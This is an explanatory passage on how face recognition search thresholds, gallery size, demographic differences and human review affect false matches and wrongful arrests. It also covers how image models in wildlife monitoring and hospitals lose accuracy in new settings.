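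A search compares one photograph with a whole database, called a gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes two ways to run it. In an "investigation", the similarity threshold is zero, and the program returns a ranked list of fixed length for a person to examine. In an "identification", the program returns only candidates that score above a threshold. In one example, the best three candidates score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. A threshold of 3.0 returns only the first, and someone who sees only that result can't tell that another candidate scored almost as high.

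### When the person is not in the database

If a face recognition program always returns a fixed number of candidates, all of them will be wrong when the person in the photograph isn't in the gallery of known faces. Grother therefore puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100% for such searches. A nearest-mean classifier has the same problem, because it assigns every picture to the class with the closest mean, even a picture of a brick wall that belongs to none of its classes. Either program can return nothing in these cases if it only accepts matches that meet a threshold for similarity.

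The chance that it wrongly returns someone depends on the size of the gallery. If each comparison with a different person has a false match rate of FMR, and the gallery holds N people, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for absent people that return at least one candidate. FPIR is close to N × FMR when that product is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. The chance of wrongly matching a visitor to someone on the list (FPIR) is then 500 × 0.000001, or 1 in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets about five false matches a day. If one real cheat also visits each day and is always recognised, only one match in six is correct, even though the program is wrong about only 0.05% of visitors.

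The same false match rate would be too high for a national database. With 12 million people in the gallery, each search would produce 12 false matches on average. To match the casino's one false match per 2,000 searches, the false match rate would have to fall to about 1 in 24 billion. Operators usually raise the threshold for larger galleries, but this also makes the program miss more people who are in the gallery. Grother notes that some algorithms don't follow the formula and keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) roughly constant as the gallery grows.

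NIST's tests do include galleries this large. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in the latest evaluation for searches of 12 million mugshots. It also reported over 40% fewer errors in visa and border searches than its 2025 algorithm made. The announcement gives no absolute error rates, so the improvement could be from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that in an earlier round NEC missed 0.15% of people at a fixed false-positive rate. A miss rate covers only searches for people who are in the gallery, so the casino also needs to know how often the program matches people who aren't.

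### One threshold for different groups

A false match rate is an average, and the rate can vary greatly between groups of people. Grother reports results for a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm with a threshold meant to give a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

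The differences also appear in searches. In NIST's search tests, each algorithm had a threshold that gave an FPIR of about 0.002, or 1 in 500, for Eastern European women. In the example Grother highlights, the rate for East Asian women was 1 in 16. At those rates, searching for 10,000 women from each group, none of them in the gallery, would wrongly return a candidate for about 20 of the Eastern European women and 625 of the East Asian women.

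Some algorithms developed in China have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This suggests that the choice of training photographs affects these rates, although companies' algorithms also differ in other ways.

The number of false positives also depends on who is in the gallery. Suppose it contains 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. Two different people from group A falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two from group B once in 10 million, and people from different groups never match. For 1,000 searches from each group, Grother's approximation gives 200 false positives in group A and 8 in group B. Group A makes up a fifth of the gallery but accounts for 96% of the false positives, a disparity that a casino would miss if it measured only its overall rate.

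### Unusual photographs

Grother says that a leading algorithm will now always find the right person if that person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is recent enough, nobody has manipulated the new photograph, and its quality is within certain limits. These conditions roughly describe a familiar input, though Grother lists further exceptions, such as twins.

Ageing is a form of covariate shift, because the person is the same but looks different. A 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms handled ageing much better.

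Poor photographs can also cause false matches. Grother shows that comparing very small pictures, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce a high similarity score for two different people. When the head is turned to the side, the program misses more correct matches and accepts more false ones. A threshold chosen on good photographs therefore doesn't guarantee the same false match rate on blurry ones from a security camera. Grother advises keeping such pictures out of the network, which requires a separate check of their quality.

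Twins and siblings are harder to screen out because their photographs are ordinary. They account for some of the highest scores between different people in NIST's tests. Other apparent false matches are actually correct, because the database mistakenly lists one person under two identities. The contaminated ImageNet test sets had similar labelling errors.

### The algorithm's error and the user's error

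When a police search returns a fixed number of candidates, a person decides whether any of them is the suspect. NIST (2019) found that this human review was often unavoidable with the algorithms of the time because, for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish the match from false ones.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery. If a reviewer wrongly picks someone from 10% of the candidate lists, the searches produce 100 false leads. If a threshold lets only 1% of the searches return a candidate, the reviewer sees 10 lists and, at the same error rate, produces one false lead. The real number would probably be higher, because the candidates who pass the threshold look most like the suspect.

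People are not very good at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother considers current algorithms far better at this, especially when the people comparing them are tired, rushed or untrained. He thinks people may still do better at ruling someone out, for example by finding a small mark that appears in only one of the photographs. A reviewer has to rule people out when the suspect isn't in the gallery.

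A user can also undo a threshold's protection by lowering it. In Grother's example of a Clearview AI search, a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user then lowers it to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. If the leads show different people, at least one is wrong. The US Department of Justice advises police to set a minimum similarity score and to override it only in urgent circumstances.

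The department also tells agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of showing the scores, because users may trust a computer too readily or look for evidence that confirms its suggestion. The score in a soft prediction lets a careful reviewer notice a weak match, but a high score may discourage the same reviewer from looking closely.

Police rules are often meant to limit what a match can justify. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* treats a search result as only an investigative lead and requires further investigation to connect anyone with a crime.

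Such rules matter because wrongful arrests have happened. Grother, citing press reports, describes the arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face recognition misidentified them. Returning a lookalike is an algorithmic error, which should be expected whenever the real suspect is missing from the gallery. People then decide whether to arrest the lookalike. A lower false match rate would make the algorithmic error rarer, but it wouldn't establish how much other evidence police need before making an arrest.

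Shops have used face search too. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, having found that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches. That count alone doesn't show how accurate the algorithm was. Even with a false match rate of one in a million, Grother's imaginary casino would produce about 1,800 false matches a year. An outsider would also need to know the number of searches, the size of the gallery and the threshold to judge the algorithm, and what staff did after each match to judge the harm.

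### Wildlife cameras and other biology

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a PLOS Biology perspective with no new data, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that test scores are a poor guide to how image models perform in new places. They cite Tabak and colleagues, who in 2020 reported on a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife camera pictures from 18 studies across the United States. The network labelled about 97% of pictures correctly within its training domain, but as few as 36% in other collections from the same region.

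According to the article, a test predicts the error rate in use only if its pictures vary in the same ways as the pictures the model will be given. The distance to an animal, its angle, the background and the other species nearby can combine in so many ways that no test set includes every combination. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading, except in tightly constrained settings.

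The examples show only that a model can fail badly in a new setting despite a high test score and varied training data. They don't show how often this happens, because the article selects cases that illustrate the problem, and 36% was the worst result. A test set can be useful without including every combination. NIST's tests can't include every face or camera, but they revealed the effects of ageing and head position in advance, and an operator can check for those.

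The article also describes work on estimating the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best standard test scores weren't the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand. A wrong ranking is a different problem from a fall in accuracy, because if every model lost the same amount of accuracy in a new setting, a user could still choose the best one from the test.

The two accuracy figures don't show whether a warning score would have helped. The network's confidence on the wildlife pictures may have stayed high, or it may have fallen along with its accuracy, in which case a threshold could have caught many of the errors.

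O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test pictures, state the conditions under which they expect a model to work, and provide online tools that let users try it on their own labelled pictures. They say in a University of Exeter press release about the article, *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, that testing a model in its intended use is the only reliable way to evaluate it. They warn that people often don't notice a failure until it has done extensive damage.

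Local testing would easily have caught the wildlife failure, since 500 labelled pictures from the new site are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 36% from one of 97%. Local testing is much less useful for rare inputs. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing any. To get about 50 unfamiliar pictures, the user would have to label 50,000, and an estimated detection rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Collecting unfamiliar pictures on purpose helps only with the kinds users can anticipate.

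### New hospitals and scanners

Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, cited by O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, compared methods on six large medical image datasets. Methods that were better at detecting unfamiliar images were not better at catching a classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues' results on other kinds of images agree with this. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that detects unfamiliar scans well will also flag wrong diagnoses on ordinary scans.

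A new scanner can also change the scores of ordinary scans. Suppose a hospital keeps its old threshold, and the detector now accepts only 60% of familiar scans instead of 95%. In the example with 100,000 inputs, false alarms would rise from 4,995 to 39,960. If the detector still caught 70 of the 100 unfamiliar scans, fewer than 0.2% of its alarms would be for unfamiliar scans.

The rise in alarms would still be strong evidence that something had changed, because the hospital would expect about 5 alarms among the first 100 scans from the new machine and get about 40. It wouldn't show whether the diagnoses had become less accurate. If the hospital reset the threshold to accept 95% of the new scans, the alarms would return to their usual level even if the diagnoses were still wrong. The hospital would have to compare a sample of diagnoses with the correct answers before resetting the threshold.

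Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments with new scanners, described earlier, tested calibration on collections of images with known labels. A field test of a warning score would instead have to follow every scan, in the usual order, at a hospital that was not involved in training the classifier. It would record how many alarms were correct, how many mistakes raised no alarm, and whether doctors changed their decisions because of an alarm.

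Missed cases are the hardest to measure. In the opening example, the detector accepts 94,935 inputs, of which 30 are unfamiliar. If experts checked a random 1,000 of the accepted inputs, they would find 0.3 unfamiliar ones on average. Most checks would find none, and the hospital could easily conclude that the detector misses nothing. Police forces have a similar gap in their evidence. Wrongful arrests become known when the arrested person proves their innocence, but estimating an error rate also requires records of the searches that returned nobody, the candidates whom reviewers rejected, and the suspects whom the program failed to find.
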